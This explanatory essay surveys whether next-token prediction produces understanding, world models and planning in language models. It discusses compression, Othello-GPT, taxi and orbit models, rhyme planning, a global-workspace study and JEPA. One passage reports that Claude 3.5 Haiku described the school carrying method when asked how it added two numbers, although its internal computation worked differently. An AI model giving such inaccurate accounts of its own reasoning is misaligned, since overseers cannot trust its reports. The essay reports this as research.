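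Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this method to test language models on images and speech. They split a gigabyte of each into 2,048-byte pieces and kept the models' parameters fixed, so a model could adapt to a piece only while processing it. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, was trained mainly on text but compressed both better than the standard programs designed for them.

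| Compressor | Images: share of original size | Speech: share of original size |
|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG (for images) | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (for audio) | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 43.4% | 16.4% |

These percentages don't count the size of the model, which the recipient also needs. Llama 2's parameters take up 14 gigabytes, so sending them with one gigabyte of images would make the package over 14 times as large as the original.

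The small transformer more than doubled the size of the data, so the larger models had learned something about finding patterns that the small one hadn't. But a compressor can save a lot of space by relying on the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, without recognising what is in the picture, so the result is better evidence of general pattern-finding than of understanding.

Delétang and colleagues also turned compressors into predictors. If adding "cat" to a text makes the compressed file grow less than adding "dog" does, the compressor in effect predicts that "cat" is more likely. Even gzip is a next-token predictor in this sense, and nobody thinks gzip understands anything. Sutskever's argument therefore depends on how good the predictions are.

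Converting a compressor into a predictor doesn't always work well. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that a good compressor can be converted into a good predictor if the compressor preserves the alphabetical order of texts, as arithmetic coding does. Without that condition, the guarantee fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. For example, a file might contain a million random-looking digits, followed by the short key that a program used to generate them. A compressor can read the key at the end and store only that. A left-to-right predictor sees the digits first and, if the program is cryptographically secure, can do little better than guess. This is a counterexample to any simple version of the second premise, because the process behind the digits is short and simple, but an efficient predictor gains almost nothing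 by representing it before seeing the key.

Human text is rarely like this, and models that compress it better also tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. Huang and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between compression and these scores, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models. Sutskever would expect this result, but it could also arise simply because larger models with more training data improve at both.

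The link between compression and understanding is partly philosophical. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes a tradition that treats compression as central to understanding, and says that language models have made the question newly urgent. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, replaced long tables of planets' positions with a few short rules. But gzip also shortens repeated text without understanding it, so the kind of compression must matter too.

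### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a perfect general-purpose predictor. It would consider every computer program that could have produced the data so far, weight each program by 2^(−length in bits), and average their predictions. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence weights environments the same way.

Suppose the data are 0101010101, and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 15-bit program prints "01" five times and then prints only 1s. The shorter program gets 2⁵ = 32 times as much weight, so the predictor gives a 32/33 chance, or about 97%, that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1, the predictor rules out the shorter program.

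Over a sequence of any length, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program in bits. Suppose a billion-bit program, about 125 megabytes, predicted human text as well as any program could. Over 10 trillion tokens, Solomonoff induction's total loss would be at most a billion bits higher, or 0.0001 bits per token on average.

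This supports the second premise, because the ideal predictor gives weight to the programs that could have produced the text and eventually predicts almost as well as if it had known the right one from the start. But nobody can build this predictor because, as Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, no general algorithm can determine which programs will eventually produce the observed data and which will run forever without doing so. A transformer doesn't search through programs, and its training carries no such guarantee. Even Solomonoff's guarantee covers only predictions, so it doesn't require the predictor to distinguish between programs that always produce the same text.

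### Rare words that matter

A model's loss is an average over all tokens, so a word can be decisive for the plot but hardly affect the loss. Suppose the detective novel has 100,000 tokens and six suspects, and a model's average loss is 2 bits per token. If the model gives each suspect an equal probability, its loss on the culprit's name is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. If it solves the mystery and gives the right name a probability of 95%, that loss is 0.07 bits. Solving the mystery therefore reduces the total loss by about 2.5 bits and the average from 2 to 1.999975. If the novel has 5,000 commas, reducing the loss on each by 0.01 bits reduces the total by 50 bits, which is 20 times as much.

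We also can't tell from the loss whether a model has more to learn. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people could often have written something else. *Know Your Limits* (2025) describes this as uncertainty inherent in language, and researchers have to estimate its size. A loss of 2 bits could come almost entirely from this uncertainty, or it could come partly from many clues that the model has missed.

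A supporter of Sutskever can reply that the same skill helps with many texts. Keeping track of who knows what improves predictions of court records, emails and gossip, as well as the last pages of novels. As a model runs out of easy improvements, further progress must come increasingly from hard ones. This reply is good for skills that help with many texts, but weaker for skills that help with only a few. The star-graph experiments also show that training can miss even a large improvement.

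Cao and Vempala's theorem about passing every small tester doesn't remove the problem, because they average a tester's advantage over every position in a document. A tester that detected only a wrong name at the end of this novel would have an advantage of at most 0.00001. A model could therefore name the wrong culprit every time and still satisfy the theorem with a tolerance of 0.01.

### Shortcuts

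A model may also predict the culprit without following the clues. In detective novels, the murderer is often someone the author introduces early and then seems to forget. If a model could use such conventions to give the right name a probability of 60%, its loss on the name would be only 0.74 bits. Following the clues as well could then reduce that loss by about 0.66 bits, compared with 2.5 without the shortcut, so training would reward solving the crime much less. The shortcut also wouldn't help solve real crimes, because real murderers don't follow literary conventions.

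The usual reply is that a shortcut makes predictions worse wherever it fails, so training on more varied text should favour methods that work more widely. Limited capacity also favours one general method over thousands of tricks. But training never penalises a shortcut that works throughout the training text, and only slightly penalises one that nearly always works. Researchers therefore need to measure how well a model's methods carry over to new situations.

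Sutskever has become less optimistic about this. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". This is compatible with his earlier argument, because a model can understand more as it predicts better and still be a much poorer learner than a person. But his claim about generalization is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting text extremely well is enough for a model to learn the processes behind the text in a form it can use anywhere.

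### What text leaves out

Different events can lead people to write the same thing. If a diary says only "had eggs for breakfast", a model can't learn whether the eggs were fried, however much it trains on that diary, because the entry fits both possibilities equally well.

Sutskever replies that a great deal of information about the world gets into text, though slowly. A network trained only on text can learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue, because people write about colours in ways that reflect how they look. He estimated that a person hears only about a billion words in a lifetime and so needs other sources of information, while a network can be trained on trillions. He thinks that something easy to learn by sight may also be possible to learn from text, but only from a lot of it.

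His example shows that text contains more about the visible world than we might expect. But an exchange rate between text and sensory experience works only if text contains the information at all. People write a lot about which colours go together, but very little about how firmly to hold an egg. For a machine that only discusses cooking, the missing details may not matter, because they rarely affect what anyone writes. A robot in a kitchen would need them, but it could learn them from its own sensors.

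### Predicting people's mistakes

A model that predicts what people write must also predict the false things they write. Popular articles often follow "We only use" with "10% of our brains", so a model that minimised its loss would give this myth a high probability in that context. This is consistent with Sutskever's argument, because human error is one of the processes that produce text. A good predictor would learn that advertisements for brain-training games repeat the myth and that neurology textbooks don't, and knowing what is true would help it learn this.

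Whether the model then tells the truth depends on its objective. Sutskever told Huang that pretraining alone doesn't make a model truthful, and that this requires post-training. An accurate predictor might be able to identify a claim as false and still produce it, as an actor does when playing a fool.

Patel further objected that a model trained to imitate people may never surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, the model could infer how they would behave from what it has learned about ordinary people. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. This is the least secure part of his case. Training compares a model's predictions only with text that real people wrote, so the model may learn how a genius sounds without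 learning to produce the insights.

Another answer is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist who measures a melting point only has to copy the number from an instrument, while a model has to infer it from information about the substance. Perfect prediction would therefore require more than human ability. But this makes the third premise harder to satisfy, because training may stop far short of prediction that difficult.

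*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the same issue with an example in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before giving a new answer. The page argues that a model that could predict such answers would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That seems right if the model can reliably predict answers to new questions. But a low average loss on internet text doesn't show that a model can do this, since very few of the tokens in that text are new answers by physicists.

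### Can a simple objective produce a complex mind?

Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a team at Google DeepMind, debated this question with LeCun in 2025 as part of the *Scientific Controversies* series at Pioneer Works in New York. When the host, physicist Janna Levin, asked whether language models understand, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to TeamDay's summary, *Do LLMs Understand?*

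Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution. According to The Decoder, he argued that a simple rule, such as having as many offspring as possible or making as few prediction errors as possible, can produce great complexity at a large enough scale. He pointed out that models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. This is his best evidence, because the models can't have memorized the answers. However, the systems that do best at such problems have usually had reinforcement learning too, so their success doesn't show what prediction achieves by itself.

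The blogger Scott Alexander develops the comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, but we don't think about reproduction when we do a maths problem. Alexander adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If people can think even though prediction shaped their brains, then training a language model to predict text doesn't prove that it can't think.

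The comparison with evolution is a good reply to anyone who infers a system's nature directly from its training objective, but it doesn't show that a simple objective will produce a mind. Evolution also produced bacteria and ferns, which reproduce very successfully without thinking. A defender of the comparison could say that predicting text is more likely to lead to thought than reproduction is, because people's thoughts affect so much of what they write. That may be true, but it is a claim about text that the comparison doesn't support.

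LeCun's best point was that prediction hasn't worked nearly as well outside text. A language model can give a probability to every token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. He said that 20 years of attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed to produce an understanding of the physical world. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument because its premises seem to apply to video as well as they do to text. Physical processes produce the pixels, and the best prediction of the pixels depends on those processes. If training on video hasn't been as successful, the premises alone can't explain why training on text has worked so well.

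The difficulty with video may be a severe version of the problem with the detective novel. Most of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of every leaf, is almost impossible to predict and has little to do with what matters in the scene, so a model can use most of its capacity on irrelevant detail. People leave out most of this detail when they write text. LeCun wants models to predict abstract representations of video, which are meant to leave it out too.

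LeCun still thinks that fluent language misleads people. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said of language models that "they fool us into thinking they are smart". Sutskever's argument is a reason to doubt that this impression is entirely false, since understanding what a text is about often helps to predict it. Next-token training pushes a network to model the world, especially where doing so would improve many predictions and no shortcut would work as well. But training doesn't guarantee this result, and it may never find the model that would predict best.

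Researchers therefore can't tell from the training objective alone whether a particular language model has a world model. Wrong answers don't settle the question either. Chedid divides a predictor's avoidable loss into two parts: information that its internal representation has lost, and information that the representation contains but the output stage uses badly. A network that names the wrong murderer might not represent who did it, or it might represent this but fail to use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by studying the network itself.

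## Whether next-token predictors form world models and plans inside

A definition of AGI that requires a world model or a planner excludes language models only if they lack that component. Engineers don't build either one into a transformer, but training might produce something that does the same job. Researchers have looked inside networks to find out, and their answers depend partly on what they mean by a world model.

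### What would count as a world model

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) collects several definitions of "world model" in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Some require only an internal representation that simulates part of the outside world. Others also require it to capture causes and effects, leave out needless detail, and be easy for the system to use. In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action, as it does in LeCun's design.

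Mitchell also describes a scale by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can help to answer. Her examples come from the solar system:

| Kind of model | A question it can answer | A question it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Any question whose answer it has stored | Anything else |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will Mercury be relative to Earth tomorrow? |
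| Orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) | Where will Mercury be relative to Earth tomorrow? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
| Simulator that includes gravity | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Depends on how detailed it is |

Mitchell thinks a language model's ability to follow who is doing what in a story might be like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She knew of little evidence that language models contain anything like a simulator. Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, says a world model can leave out details but has to be stable and trustworthy.

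Researchers also need to know whether a network uses what it represents. Suppose a network reads that Anna put her keys in a drawer and Ben moved them to a shelf. Researchers could train a small separate program, called a probe, to work out the keys' location from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. To check, they could change the numbers to indicate the drawer and see whether the network now writes that the keys are there.

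Even that wouldn't show that the model can predict the results of actions. It might correctly track the keys but be unable to predict that they would fall if someone tipped the shelf. A planner like LeCun's has to make such predictions for several possible actions and then choose one.

### A network that tracks a game board

The best-known experiment on this question uses Othello, a game played on an 8×8 board. Players take turns placing a tile so that it traps a line of the opponent's tiles, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million computer-generated games. Its input was a list of moves such as E3, D3, C5, and it learned to predict a legal next move. The training data didn't describe the board or indicate that there were two players. Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the model's moves were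 almost always legal.

Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, did badly. More powerful probes got about 98% right, but Mitchell was unimpressed because a powerful probe could recover the list of moves from the network and work out the board itself. The model of the board would then be in the probe rather than in Othello-GPT.

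She changed her mind after a follow-up by Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind. Nanda and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect if a tile belonged to the player who had just moved, rather than if it was black or white, and the probes were 99.5% accurate. The network did represent the board, but relative to whoever was moving. An inspector who searches only for the categories people use may therefore miss a representation.

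The network also uses this representation. When the researchers altered the activations that encoded the board, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the claims by Nanda and colleagues but failed.

In 2024, students in a training programme run by Nanda studied how the network works out the state of the board and found that it uses many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. One neuron, for example, follows roughly the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as "yours". Some rules are wrong in some positions, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions with a complicated system of circles on circles. She points out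 that such rules wouldn't transfer easily to a 10×10 board, whereas a person who understood Othello could switch at once.

So Othello-GPT has an accurate representation of the board and uses it, but computes it in a way that is neither compact nor general. Looking ahead would also have helped it little in training, because the games contained legal moves without any strategy. Predicting those moves required tracking the present position, but not working out where a move would lead. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of the current state, but almost no evidence about planning.

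### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict well with a very inaccurate model of the world. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on New York taxi routes, and the models gave turn-by-turn directions with near-perfect accuracy without having formed an accurate map of the city. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

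Vafa and colleagues tested the implied map in two ways. If two routes end at the same junction, a model with a coherent map should allow the same onward journeys from both. If they end at different junctions, it should recognise that the possible onward journeys differ. The transformers did poorly on these tests, and the maps the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers included streets that couldn't exist. In the same way, a driver who keeps to familiar routes can give good directions for years while being wrong about where the side streets lead, until a road closure exposes the mistake.

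In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues published *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which applies a similar idea to physics. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict accurately where planets would go next. Newton's law of gravitation explains all such orbits with one formula:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the forces. If it had already found Newton's law, this should have been easy. But the forces it predicted didn't follow the law, and the formulas that best described them differed between sets of solar systems.

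This is a demanding test. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and we would still say that Kepler had a model of the solar system. On Andreas's scale, the transformer may have had something like an orrery, which predicts positions without representing any forces. The failure matters most for questions that an orrery can't answer, such as what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

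The main results of both studies come from small transformers trained on one kind of data, so they don't show what a large language model represents. Othello-GPT has the same limitation, although people often cite it as evidence for the other side. These experiments show that low prediction error is compatible with very different internal models, some much better than others.

The training data seem to matter a lot. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers trained on random choices formed better models than those trained on sensible ones, and Li and colleagues had less success when they trained on games between people. This may be because random play includes what happens after bad moves, which good players rarely make. If so, the taxi model's problems are partly due to training on the routes of efficient drivers, who seldom take wrong turns, and a different architecture trained on the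 same routes might have the same gaps.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Ordinary language models sometimes prepare for words they won't write until later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They approximated parts of the model with a second network, whose 30 million "features" are easier to interpret than the original neurons. A feature might respond to a particular word or rhyme. They traced how the features affected one another, then checked the results by changing the same features in the original model.

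In one example, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, because it sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

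The researchers could also choose the line's last word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, they activated a feature for "green" at the line break, and the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break, so the model seems to have selected its rhyme at that point.

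The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool missed some plans. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments, because the company doesn't release the model's parameters.

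Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, therefore used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they took the model's average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with each word and calculated

change = 1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

They made this change at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model continue. All but the weakest models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without the change. For example, Google's Gemma2 9B had ended a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers steered it toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

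Maar and colleagues tested whether language models plan a rhyme in advance or find one only when they reach the end of the line. They removed a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then had the model complete what was left. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had been leading toward it. The researchers found something similar in answers to questions. Steering a model from "eye" to "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often, even though the article comes before the noun.

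These effects appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so next-token prediction alone can teach a network to prepare for a later word. The effects were stronger after instruction tuning, and they also appeared in the smallest models.

A poet's plan affects the whole line, which may explain why this result differs from the star-graph experiments, in which small transformers failed to learn to look ahead. If a model can guess that the poet is heading for "rabbit", it can better predict "like" several words earlier, so training repeatedly rewards the guess. In a star graph, looking ahead helps with only the first step.

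Preparing for a rhyme is a modest kind of planning. The model had both "rabbit" and "habit" available, but nobody showed that it predicted how the line would turn out with each word and then compared the results. Maar and colleagues say that writing rhymes requires only limited planning ability. They also found that the attention heads most important for rhyming in Gemma2 9B contributed little to answering questions. If each kind of task has its own mechanism, finding one doesn't establish that the model has a general planner.

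### A shared workspace for concepts

The broadest evidence for a general-purpose structure comes from commercial models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, compares the inside of several Claude models to global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel outside our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared "workspace" that many of them can read.

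To find something similar in Claude, the researchers asked which internal activity makes the model more likely to say a given word, either now or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of (change in the final layer's vector ÷ small change in this layer's vector)

where J is a matrix, since both vectors have many components. They averaged over 1,000 prompts because they wanted to find concepts that the model could talk about in general, not just words that it was about to write. Multiplying a layer's vector by J and converting the result into scores for each token gives a list of the words that the model is disposed to say.

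When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in this list in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

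One representation can also serve many purposes. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as we would expect if different parts of the network used the same representation. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

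Gurnee and colleagues report three structural signs of a workspace:

- These word-like representations carry useful content only in a band of middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Later layers mostly prepare the next token.
- The capacity is small. Typically about 25 of the word directions are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.
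- Later parts of the network respond to these directions much more strongly than to others, and a small set of attention heads carries them from one token to the next.

The model relies on the workspace for some tasks but not others. Given a passage in Spanish, it correctly named a Spanish-language author, Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Suppressing the workspace more broadly reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero at the strongest level of suppression, while the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics fell less if the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

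The pretrained model had this workspace before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant, so the researchers conclude that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce it. They don't know how early in training it appears or whether small models have one.

They also don't claim that Claude has all of the architecture the theory attributes to the brain. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information passes through a transformer's layers once for each token, whereas in the brain it circulates through loops. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss much of what the model represents. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

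The method's most important limitation for the question of world models is that it lists concepts without the relations between them. A list containing "cup", "table" and "on" could describe a cup on a table or a table on a cup. A world model has to represent the difference. The network may represent it in a way the method can't detect, but the experiments don't show that it does.

Most of this evidence also comes from a company studying its own models. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory the study uses, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic changed the study partly in response to their questions. Outsiders can at least try the method on other models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does by reproducing a small example on an open model.

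### Shallow and deep mechanisms in one model

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if a single model uses many kinds of mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a hierarchy. At the bottom are memorised passages, statistics about which words follow which, and rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. Above these, they distinguish three kinds of understanding:

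1. *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
2. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
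3. *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a general rule that explains them.

The third kind can appear suddenly. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time. With further training, it may abruptly start getting the new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests it has replaced its memorised answers with something simpler.

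A model that develops a more advanced mechanism may still use simpler ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by first identifying Texas and partly through a shortcut that skips this step. When it adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates a total near 92, another uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, so its explanation revealed little about how it had added the numbers.

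If Beckmann and Queloz are right, "Does this model have a world model?" is too broad a question. A model might represent the geography of France in a form it can use for many purposes but rely on memorised phrases for a less familiar country, so a test on one country would be poor evidence about the other. People are uneven too, and Mitchell thinks we probably combine abstract models with rules of thumb. But she suspects our limited memory and energy force us to find general principles, while a network with billions of parameters can rely on far more special-case rules.

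Whether the upper levels of the hierarchy count as "understanding" is partly a philosophical choice. Beckmann and Queloz start from the view that understanding means grasping connections, and someone who thinks it requires consciousness or contact with the world won't accept that. Their hierarchy can still help such a critic predict how a model will handle new situations.

### Whether a learned component satisfies the definition

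Rejecting a component because it developed during training would be hard to justify, even though most architectural definitions read like lists of parts for an engineer to build. Nobody designed the human prefrontal cortex, and children learn much of what they know about the world from experience. A rule that counted only designed components would exclude humans, the one clear example of general intelligence.

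Some definitions might exclude learned components for another reason. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* gives credit only when a dedicated, identifiable module performs a function. Claude's workspace is identifiable, since researchers can say which layers it occupies, and when they suppress it, some abilities fail while others survive. Neurologists use similar evidence to work out what a brain region does. But the workspace shares its layers and vectors with everything else in the network, so it isn't a separate module, as LeCun's world model would be. It could meet a functional requirement, in Wang's sense, without meeting a structural one.

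A separate world model has a practical advantage, because an engineer can make a planner consult it before every action. A trained network may use its internal representation for one task and bypass it for another, as Claude did when it continued the Spanish passage. That doesn't matter when the shortcut works, but it could be dangerous if a robot has a correct representation of a hot stove and acts without using it. Reliability is therefore a reason to prefer designed modules, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires them.

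Having a separate world model doesn't guarantee that the model is good either. If an engineer installed the taxi network in a car as its world model, the car would have the required module but would still get lost when a street was closed.

A better requirement would specify what the component has to do. For example, a system might have to predict the results of several possible actions in an unfamiliar situation and use those predictions to choose one. Examiners could change the situation, as Vafa and colleagues did with detours, and researchers could alter the system's internal predictions to see whether its choice changed. The studies of Claude and the open models show that language models can prepare for a later word and reuse one concept to answer many questions. They don't show a model comparing the results of several actions within its layers, rather than in a written chain of thought.

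## Learning from the senses, from action and over time

Critics of next-token prediction often say that a model trained on text lacks sensory input, the chance to act and see what happens, and lasting learning, all of which people and animals have. Any of these gaps might explain why nobody has shown a language model comparing the results of several actions within its layers. But filling one gap may leave the others open. For example, adding a camera doesn't give a model goals, and an agent that acts all day may still retain nothing from it the next morning.

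### How much has a four-year-old seen?

LeCun supports the first criticism with a calculation. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, recorded a version of it that compares a four-year-old with the largest language models:

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 2 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data. The multiplication gives about 58, which is close enough for a rough estimate.

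At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he revised both totals to around 10¹⁴ bytes (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He now assumes 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes each, and only one byte per second for each nerve fibre. That gives 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the model and 1.15 × 10¹⁴ for the child, so the child's total is 1.3 times the model's, down from 58 times. Most of the change comes from the assumption about nerve fibres. Common estimates of what the optic nerve carries, between 1 and 10 megabits per second, would give the child 0.7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹³ bytes, which is less than the model's total.

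A byte from the eye also usually carries less information than a byte of text, because what we see now is nearly the same as what we saw a moment ago. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs exactly this redundancy. He has a point, since a model can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only if the visible part contains information about it. But then the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a child can learn, since a child who stared at a wall for four years would receive just as many.

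People blind from birth are a bigger problem for the argument, because they receive almost none of the data in LeCun's calculation yet grow up as intelligent as anyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images in current models' training data. A defender of LeCun could reply that blind children learn about objects by handling them and about rooms by moving through them. That seems right, but it suggests that acting on the world matters more than the volume of visual data.

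Children get far less language than models do, though. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound on what a child hears at about a million words a month, or 48 million in four years. A model trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens gets several hundred thousand times as much. Blind children learn to talk from about as many words as sighted children, so vision can't be the main reason children need fewer words than models. This weakens a reply LeCun could make, that children need fewer words because they have seen what the words are about. Children may instead have a better way of learning.

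### Predicting a description instead of the picture

LeCun also argues, independently of any byte count, that video is too unpredictable to predict pixel by pixel. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and engineers train a model to minimise the squared error of each pixel. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best guess is 0.5, which is grey. The model therefore predicts a faint ball on both sides, although the real ball will be on only one.

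The blur comes from this way of measuring error, not from predicting pixels. A diffusion model can produce one sharp future at random instead of averaging them all, but it still has to generate detail that is irrelevant to catching the ball.

JEPA, short for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, avoids predicting the detail. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for video, which they trained at Meta with LeCun as a co-author:

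1. The software hides some patches of a video clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
3. A second encoder turns the whole clip into vectors. Its parameters are a running average of the first encoder's.
4. A predictor uses the first set of vectors to guess the second encoder's vectors for the hidden patches.
5. Training reduces the difference between the guesses and those vectors.

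The target is a learned description, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, and keep the path of a moving object.

The danger is that the encoder leaves out everything. If it gave every clip the same vector, the predictor would always be right, so the loss would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2's slowly changing second encoder helps prevent it, though the theory of why this works is incomplete.

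Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a more direct method. Their system encodes each frame as 192 numbers and has a two-part loss:

loss = (predicted vector − actual vector)² + 0.1 × (penalty for not looking like a bell curve)

To calculate the penalty, the software projects a batch of vectors onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a normal distribution. If the encoder gave every frame the same vector, the values along each direction would be identical instead of normally distributed, and the penalty would be large. To keep the penalty low, the encoder has to give different frames different vectors.

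Collapse could also affect language models, because some researchers want them to reason by predicting their own next hidden vector, without writing a token. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that predicting hidden vectors with low loss doesn't guarantee good text. A model whose hidden vector never changed would predict that vector perfectly, but its best prediction of text would be to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of the preceding text.

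Perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee accurate prediction of hidden states either. Hong constructs a perfect next-token predictor whose hidden vector includes a part that the output stage ignores. Errors in that part never affect the ordinary loss, but they add up when the model feeds its hidden vector back to itself. After eight steps, the expected squared error is eight times as large as after one. In a more stable example, where each step shrinks past errors by 10%, it reaches only about 4.3 times the one-step error after eight steps and levels off at 5.3 times. These theorems show that neither kind of prediction guarantees the other without further conditions, but they concern simplified processes, and Hong didn't measure the effect in a trained language model.

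### Choosing actions by predicting their results

A model that fills in hidden patches can't yet plan, because it can't predict what the robot's own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore built V-JEPA 2-AC by freezing the video encoder and training a new 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current frame and a movement, the predictor outputs the vectors it expects for the next frame.

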